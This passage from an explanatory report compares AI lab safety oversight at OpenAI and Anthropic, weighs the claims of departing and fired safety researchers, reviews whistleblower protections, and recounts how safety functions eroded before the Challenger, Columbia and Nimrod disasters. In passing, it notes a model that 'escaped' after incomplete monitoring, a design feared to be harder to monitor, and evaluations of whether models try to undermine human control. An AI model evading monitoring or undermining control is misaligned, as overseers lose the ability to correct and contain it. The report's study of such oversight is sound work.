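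OpenAI published version 2 of the framework seven months later, with no known change in the committee's membership. OpenAI therefore dropped several commitments while its overseers were more independent of Altman than before. The committee may have agreed with the changes, since even some critics thought version 2 was the better document. It also had little formal say in them, because leadership decides on amendments. Version 2 gives the committee only "visibility into processes" and the right to review leadership's decisions.

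### The attorneys general's conditions

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan for a year and set conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the main condition required decisions about safety and security to come before financial considerations.

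The committee now belongs to the Foundation. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can still attend all of the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about AI safety decisions. He told Fortune that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had.

Under California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the committee can require more safeguards or halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. This power could matter a lot if OpenAI weakens its framework again. If OpenAI raised a threshold, the committee could still stop a model that no longer reached it, but it would have to act on its own initiative because the model wouldn't trigger the framework's stricter rules.

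Kolter's access also makes up for part of what directors lost in April 2025, when OpenAI dropped its promise to send them monthly reports. But if executives tell the company's board very little, Kolter won't learn much either.

Version 2 of the framework gives "the Board" the power to reverse decisions, but the restructuring left OpenAI with two boards. Taylor chairs both, and the Foundation controls the company, so the ambiguity probably makes no difference while everyone agrees. In a dispute, someone would have to decide which board the clause refers to.

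In 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He kept his government post but recused himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations, so the government lost his help with evaluations when he joined the committee.

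Two of the committee's members, Kolter and Christiano, could read a technical safety report and find its weak points themselves. The committee has also had more continuity than the staff it oversees. Kolter has been chair since September 2024, longer than any of the three heads of preparedness held that job.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the details of its Long-Term Benefit Trust on the day it published version 1.0 of the RSP. It described the Trust as "an independent body of five financially disinterested members". The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect directors. At first it could elect one of the board's five directors, rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By 2026 the board had seven seats and the Trust could fill four. The Trust can also remove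 the directors it elects.

The Trust initially had a small role under the RSP. Version 1.0 required the board to consult the Trust before approving any change to the policy, and to approve the tests for dangerous abilities in advance. Version 2.0 dropped the advance approval of tests because, Anthropic said, its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. Directors probably couldn't keep up with the details, but advance approval had also made it harder for staff to choose a test after seeing how a model performed.

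Anthropic expanded its overseers' powers in 2026. Version 3.0 introduced the rule that the board and the Trust must give "explicit approval" to Risk Reports that rely on comparisons with rivals. Version 3.2 gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews, along with regular briefings.

The table sets the main changes among the overseers beside the revisions that followed them.

| Revision | Earlier changes among the overseers |
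|---|---|
| OpenAI version 1, December 2023 | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Two of the five original trustees left; the Trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | Altman left the safety committee; Kolter became chair |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee; the Trust gained the right to elect four of seven directors |
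| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Trust-elected directors became a majority, then lost it when Kreps resigned |

When the board approved version 2.0, which widened the escape clause, the Trust had three trustees, none with a technical background in AI, and had elected only one director although it was entitled to elect more. This is the clearest case of weak oversight coinciding with weaker commitments. A full Trust might have advised against the change, but the board could have approved it anyway because it only has to consult the trustees.

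By version 3.0 the Trust was much stronger. It had added Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, in 2025, and Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, about five weeks before the rewrite. Anthropic still dropped the pause commitment. It hasn't published the trustees' advice, so the trustees may have accepted Karnofsky's arguments, or they may have objected and been overruled.

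The Trust's majority on the board was also short-lived. Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave Trust-elected directors a majority. Then Kreps resigned in May 2026, probably because of a conflict of interest, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) worked out that this left three directors elected by the Trust and three who were not, and that the chief executive could break a tie. Dario Amodei, who as chief executive helps propose changes to the RSP, could therefore have cast the deciding vote on one. There is no sign that any vote was that close, and the Trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

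### After Anthropic went public

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) warned that pressure for profits would test the company's commitment to its mission. But outside investors have little say over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven cofounders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) explained that Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside holders, own shares with no general vote.

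The general vote fills the three board seats that the Trust doesn't, so the founders, including Amodei, now have full control of those seats. If Amodei and the Trust disagreed about the RSP, only the Trust's four directors would not owe their seats to the founders.

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them, and that the Trust will really run the company only after enough founders have left. The need for employee support is a meaningful condition, because many employees joined Anthropic over safety. But OpenAI's staff had also joined a company with a safety mission, and they sided with their chief executive in 2023.

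Cuéllar raised a different question about independence when he left the Trust, less than a year after joining it, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic said that he had stepped down before taking the job and that the Trust would choose his successor in the normal way. This follows the rule that trustees must have no financial stake in the company while they serve. But a trustee who hopes for a job there later has a reason not to annoy its executives. A ban on working for Anthropic for a few years after leaving the Trust would deal with this, but would put off some good candidates.

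Existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote, but they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The notice gives an executive the chance to object before the vote, but not a veto.

### What the overseers are known to have done

Neither company publishes minutes from these bodies or says how they voted on a framework. In late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee had any part in slowing down Astra in August 2026, the decision it is most likely to have influenced.

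At Anthropic, the closest thing to a trace is version 3.2, which gave the Trust new powers over outside reviews two months after the company dropped the pause commitment. The trustees may have asked for something in return for the rewrite, or Anthropic may have run out of time to include the powers in February. The Trust's position is also unclear because as of October, loops noted, Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Trust or the voting agreement that may limit how it chooses directors.

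Some secrecy is reasonable, because directors argue more freely in private and the reports they read contain sensitive material. A company could still publish one sentence with each revision on whether its overseers approved it unanimously. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a committee objects often or never.

Critics also doubt that the directors would act against shareholders. In 2024 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said that even directors elected by the Trust owe duties to stockholders. He was confident that Anthropic wouldn't go through a crisis like OpenAI's, which is more reassuring for investors than for people who hope the board would stop a dangerous release. Anthropic replies that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's promise to the attorneys general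 is firmer because it puts safety ahead of money instead of having directors balance the two.

Expertise is a bigger problem at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but Mowshowitz thought the Trust still looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's long experience of getting regulators to approve risky products is useful, but neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher.

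The RSP doesn't promise the Trust any staff, so the Trust's right to request an outside review may be its most valuable power. But the trustees could have to make up their minds before the reviewers report back, because Anthropic gives reviewers a Risk Report up to a week after sending it to the board and the Trust, and reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to reverse that order and may eventually make this a requirement.

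The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report only if their case relies on comparing Anthropic with its rivals. If they conclude that the danger is low in absolute terms, they don't need to make that comparison or get approval. Risk Reports come out only every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks, but the policy doesn't require the board or the Trust to approve it.

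## How much weight do departing researchers' claims deserve?

The overseers work in private, so much of what outsiders know about arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic comes from people who have left. Their claims about a specific promise deserve a lot of weight, because others can check whether the company kept it. Most departing researchers have complained about their company's motives or priorities, and those claims deserve less weight.

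Five questions help to decide how far to trust a claim:

1. Does it name an obligation? A company either ran a promised test or it didn't, but people can argue forever about whether it cares enough about safety.
2. Was the speaker in a position to know? A team leader knows what resources the team received, but may be guessing about why.
3. Can anyone check the claim against a document?
4. Do other people confirm it? Ten signatures on one letter count for less than two people who noticed the same problem separately.
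5. What does the speaker gain or risk by speaking? Someone who gives up money to speak is probably sincere, though sincere people can be wrong.

The table applies these questions to six claims about OpenAI.

| Claim | Obligation | Position to know | Document | Confirmation | Gain or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike: safety had lost out to products | None named | Very good; he led Superalignment | None public | Other former staff made similar complaints | Gave up a senior job; soon joined a rival |
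| Unnamed people: Superalignment never got its 20% of computing power | Public promise | Good, if they saw the team's requests | The promise is public; usage records aren't | Several people; Leike also complained of shortages | Anonymity reduced their risk |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 without a safety board's approval | Internal review rule | Secondhand | Internal only | Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it | Had risked most of his family's wealth to speak freely |
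| William Saunders: hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | None named | Good; he worked there | Internal only | None public | Testified to Congress, where lying is a crime |
| Steven Adler: OpenAI dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models | Written framework | Inside knowledge unnecessary | Both versions are public | Anyone can compare them | Little either way |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni: OpenAI fired them on a pretext | None named | Good on their own conduct, poor on OpenAI's motives | None public | None public | Defending their reputations, at some legal risk |

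### Broken promises and complaints about priorities

Leike's statement of May 2024 is the most famous of these, and in it he did not name any rule that OpenAI had broken. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time. He was well placed to judge how the company treated his team. But even if everything he said is true, it does not establish whether OpenAI broke a commitment, because he was objecting to how the company divided its money and attention, which every company has to do.

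The claim about computing power is easier to assess because OpenAI had published a number. But it promised the 20% "over the next four years", without saying whether the team would get that share immediately or build up to it by 2027. OpenAI closed the team less than a year after making the promise, so it could argue that the promise wasn't due yet. That would be a weak defense if, as people told Fortune at the time, OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the usage records. Even if they showed that it broke the promise, that wouldn't be a breach of the Preparedness Framework, which came out five months after the promise and didn't include it.

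Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, which is a judgment about the company's character. He also made a specific factual claim. He told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022, using an early GPT-4, without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then admitted it after the article came out. Kokotajlo had only heard about the missing approval from others, but he was right, so a company's denial doesn't always deserve more weight than a former employee's secondhand account.

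Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. His claim is specific and describes access he had himself. It is evidence of a serious security problem, but not of a broken commitment, because he didn't connect it to a clause in the framework.

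Adler's point about fine-tuned models is the strongest in the table, mostly because anyone can confirm it by comparing OpenAI's 2023 and 2025 frameworks. His years at the company presumably helped him notice the change. The frameworks show only what OpenAI promised, though, and only inside evidence could show which tests it actually ran.

Counting public letters can also overstate the number of critics, because some people sign more than one. Kokotajlo signed an open letter in 2024, and Fortune reported that he and Adler both signed another letter and a court brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Another letter from the same people adds to the pressure on the company but much less to the evidence.

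### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

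The timing of the firings looked bad. Altman had said on September 12 that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Just before the firings, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. In a commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two coauthors (2026) argued that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. All three help whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. It would also have been unwise for a company to retaliate in the same week as the accord, although that doesn't rule out retaliation.

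OpenAI has explained the firings only in general terms. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later called this a "breach of trust". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it added that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

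The researchers said OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied in public that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and Wang said she was told that she had accessed an executive's email.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to a news site about Astra's design, which had raised fears that the model would be harder to monitor. They said the resulting article had hurt their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. They wrote that Balesni had been working on those limits with the knowledge of executives and directors, and that he removed sensitive details from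 documents before sharing them. They also wrote that Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it hadn't done. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, they said, she told the executive within minutes.

Another explanation emerged later that month. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, which had investigated the breach with METR. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, relayed this and a letter in which twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offense. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

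OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the recipient or the exact policy, so outsiders can't assess its charge. Employers often have legal reasons to keep quiet about people they dismiss. But Balesni invited the company to send its specific concerns directly to the three of them, which wouldn't require it to publish anything.

The researchers haven't proved that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext either. In their letter, they acknowledged that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her and that Balesni sent documents to outsiders after deciding for himself what was sensitive. They also wrote that OpenAI was developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Korbak could therefore have acted in good faith and still broken a rule, or OpenAI could have judged him by a rule that didn't exist when he acted.

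Wang's account should be the easiest to verify, because her requests to IT and her message to the executive would have left dated records. The Signal chats will be harder to verify. Many careful people use disappearing messages, but the setting may have deleted the evidence that would clear the researchers or support the company. Greenblatt may remember what the researchers told him. METR declined to comment to NPR.

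In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, in April 2024. He said the official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers months before, and that OpenAI told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the firing. Two such cases could mean that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against critics. They could also mean that safety researchers are more likely to break those rules because they need to work with outsiders more than most staff do.

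### What happened to the outside evaluators

In their letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access, a prediction that people could soon check.

OpenAI is still working with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, announced that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company to study its models and safeguards. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine what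 happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

The fear about access was better founded. Assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data where their project requires it. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

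Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but concluded that the program doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. That seems right, since an employee who couldn't use Slack or speak freely to colleagues would struggle to do most jobs. But this doesn't show that the firings caused the restrictions. A company has obvious reasons to limit what outsiders can see, so OpenAI might have offered the same terms anyway.

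Apollo's terms also affect whether the public hears from current staff. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. An employee who tells Apollo about a broken rule therefore can't count on the public learning what the rule was, but the report might at least lead to uncomfortable questions.

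### What keeps people quiet

Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which barred them from criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said within days that the company was changing its exit documents, and OpenAI later released former employees from the restriction. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but such a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out.

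Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement even though he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. Many people with similar views might have signed to keep their equity, so a friendly farewell message from someone who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is weak evidence that they were happy with its safety work.

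Anthropic had also included non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, then its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged this on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. He said the company was removing the terms from its standard agreements and wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply after a company drops its ban on criticism, so a former employee may call the company reckless but not quote the document that would prove it. This pushes people who know of a specific breach toward complaints about priorities, which sound much like those of someone who knows of no breach.

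A new job can also distort what people say. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after criticizing OpenAI, so his criticism helped his next employer. But he may just as well have chosen Anthropic because he believed the criticism. Researchers who leave for nonprofits have less commercial interest in attacking a developer, but many of those nonprofits depend on donors who worry about AI.

Current employees have the most recent information and the most to lose. The Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, described two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's chief scientist later admitted that the company hadn't fully monitored the model that escaped, which supports the warning.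 The public didn't hear about the warning until after the breach.

Employees speak up more readily in large groups. Korbak and colleagues noted that 394 people at OpenAI had signed the July petition for slowing AI development when safety requires it. Signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than accusing a named executive of breaking a specific rule, but a petition gives outsiders much less to check.

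### The "Right to Warn" and California's law

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punishing such criticism by taking away equity;
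- create an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- support open criticism by current and former staff;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the dangers the signatories worried about were legal. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and the board's Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for offering few details of the recklessness it alleged. The criticism was fair, although the letter was partly about why the signatories couldn't give those details.

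The last request is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let one employee decide that the internal channels had failed and that the public needed to know. An employee who misjudged this could publish something useful to a thief or an attacker.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, grants part of what the letter asked for. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53, they can report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with authority to investigate. The developer can't punish them for reporting it or use a contract to stop them.

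Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If employees show in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the law protects an employee who reports a breach of that framework to the attorney general. It usually doesn't protect an employee who reports only that the company has the wrong priorities. OpenAI's framework for this purpose is the Frontier Governance Framework, so reporting a breach of the older Preparedness Framework might not be protected unless the breach also violated the newer one or created a serious enough danger.

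The law would probably not have covered the conversations at the center of the October dispute. METR, Redwood Research and journalists aren't among the recipients it lists, so telling them about a catastrophic risk isn't protected in the same way as telling the attorney general. The law could cover concerns that the three raised with their managers. In their letter, they don't mention SB 53, but they ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. That would help the next person in Korbak's job whether or not OpenAI treated him fairly.

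Lawsuits may produce better evidence than open letters or company statements. A former xAI engineer has sued in California, alleging that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. California is also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while testing dangerous models.

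Both suits consist of allegations so far. Departing researchers have rarely been able to make allegations like the state's, because these concern rules OpenAI set for itself. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a judge could order the company to hand over the policies and any records of whether they were followed.

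## What happened to safety functions before disasters in spaceflight, aviation and energy?

Outsiders rarely see an AI developer's internal records, but after a fatal accident, official investigators can often read an organization's memos, count its staff and question its managers. Their reports on six disasters describe what happened beforehand to each organization's safety function, the people whose job was to check that everyone else's work was safe.

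The best evidence comes from the losses of two American space shuttles and a British military aircraft. In all three cases, cuts or reorganizations had weakened the safety function years earlier. The link between such changes and the accidents is weaker at BP and Boeing, and even the best inquiries can't show how often similar changes do no harm.

### Challenger

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket, past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, heard many hours of testimony before realizing that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

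The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could stiffen the seals. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Marshall managers and Thiokol executives rejected calls for a delay. Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the discussion.

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency. He had a staff of 20, but only one spent as much as a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall had its own reliability staff, whose director reported to the executive in charge of developing the hardware.

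NASA had once done much more safety work. In 1982, after four test flights, it declared the shuttle "operational", and managers apparently concluded that routine flights needed less checking. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while flights increased. In March 1983, NASA stopped requiring its centers to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole shuttle program. The safety director at the Johnson Space Center had proposed this change, and later said the old requirements weren't productive once the shuttle was operational.

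NASA had also lost its Crew Safety Panel, which brought engineers, project managers and astronauts together to look for dangers to the crew. The panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When its chairman, Scott Simpkinson, retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another group that took over neither its members nor its work. The Rogers Commission found that the shuttle program had no focal point for flight safety after that. But the panel had effectively stopped working in 1980, and NASA had only meant it to last through the test flights, so Simpkinson's retirement alone doesn't explain its loss.

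The Commission linked these changes to the accident through a trend in O-ring damage that nobody noticed. Engineers found damage to the O-rings in this type of joint on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to Challenger's last. Marshall had the data. Its reliability director, whose office was responsible for spotting such trends, told the Commission that the data, properly assembled, "just jumps off the page at you".

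Marshall also failed to pass on what it did notice. After one flight severely damaged a different booster joint, it placed a launch constraint on the next six flights, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the program's managers about the constraint, but it didn't.

The Commission concluded that the accident "might have been avoided" if the safety program had worked properly. That is reasonable, because a safety engineer who had plotted the damage would have had a strong argument for fixing the joint. But Marshall's managers overruled engineers who knew the joint well, and they might have overruled a safety engineer too.

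### Columbia

After the Challenger disaster, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters whose head reported directly to the administrator. It also moved management of the shuttle program from Johnson Space Center to headquarters. The Rogers Commission had wanted the new office to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA, but the office never got it. Safety staff at the individual centers still got their funding from the programs they were checking.

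In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that a silent safety program and pressure to keep to the schedule had returned.

In the decade before the accident, the shuttle program's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. The program also lost a large part of its workforce.

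| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA staff, total | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| NASA staff at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| NASA staff at Marshall | 874 | 337 | −61% |
| NASA staff at Kennedy, the launch site | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |
| Contractors | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |

These figures include everyone who worked on the shuttle, so they don't directly measure the loss of safety staff. But the director of Kennedy Space Center threatened to resign because he thought the cuts to safety work were too deep. In 2000, NASA decided that its workforce cuts had gone too far and started hiring again.

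One senior manager, Bryan O'Connor, resigned over a change to the shuttle program, which he ran from NASA headquarters. In 1996, NASA moved the program's management back to Johnson Space Center, where it had been before the Challenger accident. O'Connor objected that this would restore the flawed structure the Rogers Commission had criticized, saying, "It is a safety issue." NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, heard his arguments several times and went ahead anyway. Unlike most of the AI researchers who have resigned, O'Connor was defending a particular rule and could name the accident that led to it.

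But his departure can't have contributed much to the Columbia accident. He left because he had already lost the argument, and he returned as NASA's head of safety in 2002, before the accident. By then the safety organization under him was badly confused. One manager at Johnson had four safety roles, some for the shuttle program and others for the people who were supposed to check it. Before each launch, this manager organized a safety review for headquarters that was supposed to be independent but covered his own work.

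The staff change that the Board linked most directly to the accident was in a much smaller team. Boeing engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had run Crater, a computer model that estimated damage from debris. Boeing was moving this work to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. In October 2002, the shuttle program predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions until the end of 2003. It made a plan to train the replacements but didn't fully carry it out.

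Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from their more experienced colleagues in Huntington Beach. They used a model called Crater to assess the foam strike, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to model, and they misinterpreted the results. Neither they nor the program's managers called the Huntington Beach engineers, who might have warned them not to use Crater that way.

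Engineers had also asked for pictures of the damaged area. Managers refused, so the engineers had to try to prove that the wing was in danger without the best evidence. Engineers emailed each other their concerns, but those emails never reached the team managing the mission. Safety staff attended the important meetings and said very little. They had no resources to analyze the damage themselves, so they would have had to argue with people who knew more than they did.

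### The Nimrod

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and was lost with all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who had led the official review of the accident, explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The review had no statutory powers and worked from Ministry of Defence offices with some of the ministry's staff, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought its willingness to name the people at fault left no doubt about its independence.

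In the 1990s, the RAF's chief engineer was responsible for airworthiness (keeping aircraft safe to fly). He had a five-person audit team and personally questioned the officers in charge of each type of aircraft. One former official recalled that they would get "skinned alive" if they didn't know the state of their fleets.

Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, described how the ministry took this system apart:

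- In 2000, it abolished the post of chief engineer. Its logistics organization also began trying to cut costs by 20% within about five years.
- In 2002, it merged the RAF's flight safety inspectorate into a new body for all three armed services. The new body could audit headquarters but not the units below them.
- In 2005, it removed the senior officer who stood between the leaders of the aircraft teams and the very top of the organization.

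George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, said this last change left him feeling "abandoned". His team was trying to save money, support the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and keep aircraft more than 30 years old flying past their planned retirement. At the same time, it had to produce a safety case, the kind of structured argument for safety that OpenAI now wants for AI training.

The Nimrod's safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave concluded that Baber and a colleague had given the safety case too little attention, partly because cuts and reorganizations distracted them, and that nobody above them was checking closely enough. The changes at the top could therefore plausibly have led to this particular mistake. But some of the evidence comes from Baber, who had an interest in blaming the organization. Haddon-Cave also admitted that he couldn't easily separate the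 effects of the individual changes, though he had no doubt about their combined effect.

He put much of the responsibility on two successive heads of logistics. General Sir Sam Cowan set the 20% target without first assessing its effect on safety. Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger inherited the target, found that the program was badly behind and sped it up. Pledger told the review that he had "no idea" whether the savings were achievable, but felt he had to "salute smartly and get on with it".

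Airworthiness may have begun to decline earlier than Haddon-Cave concluded. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a website critical of his review, reports three successive cuts of 28% to the airworthiness budget from 1991. Sir Michael Alcock, one of the chief engineers Haddon-Cave admired, was in office at the time. The site is partisan, but if its figures are right, a powerful chief engineer did not protect the budget, and abolishing the post mattered less than the review suggests.

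The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. They included a new independent airworthiness authority, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009).

### BP and Boeing

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, traced some of the causes to BP's merger with the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, more than six years earlier. Amoco had a central staff for process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP gave much of this work to local managers. It also told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25% in 1999 and asked for another 25% cut for 2005. Texas City's central training staff fell from 28 people to eight, and refinery managers changed often.

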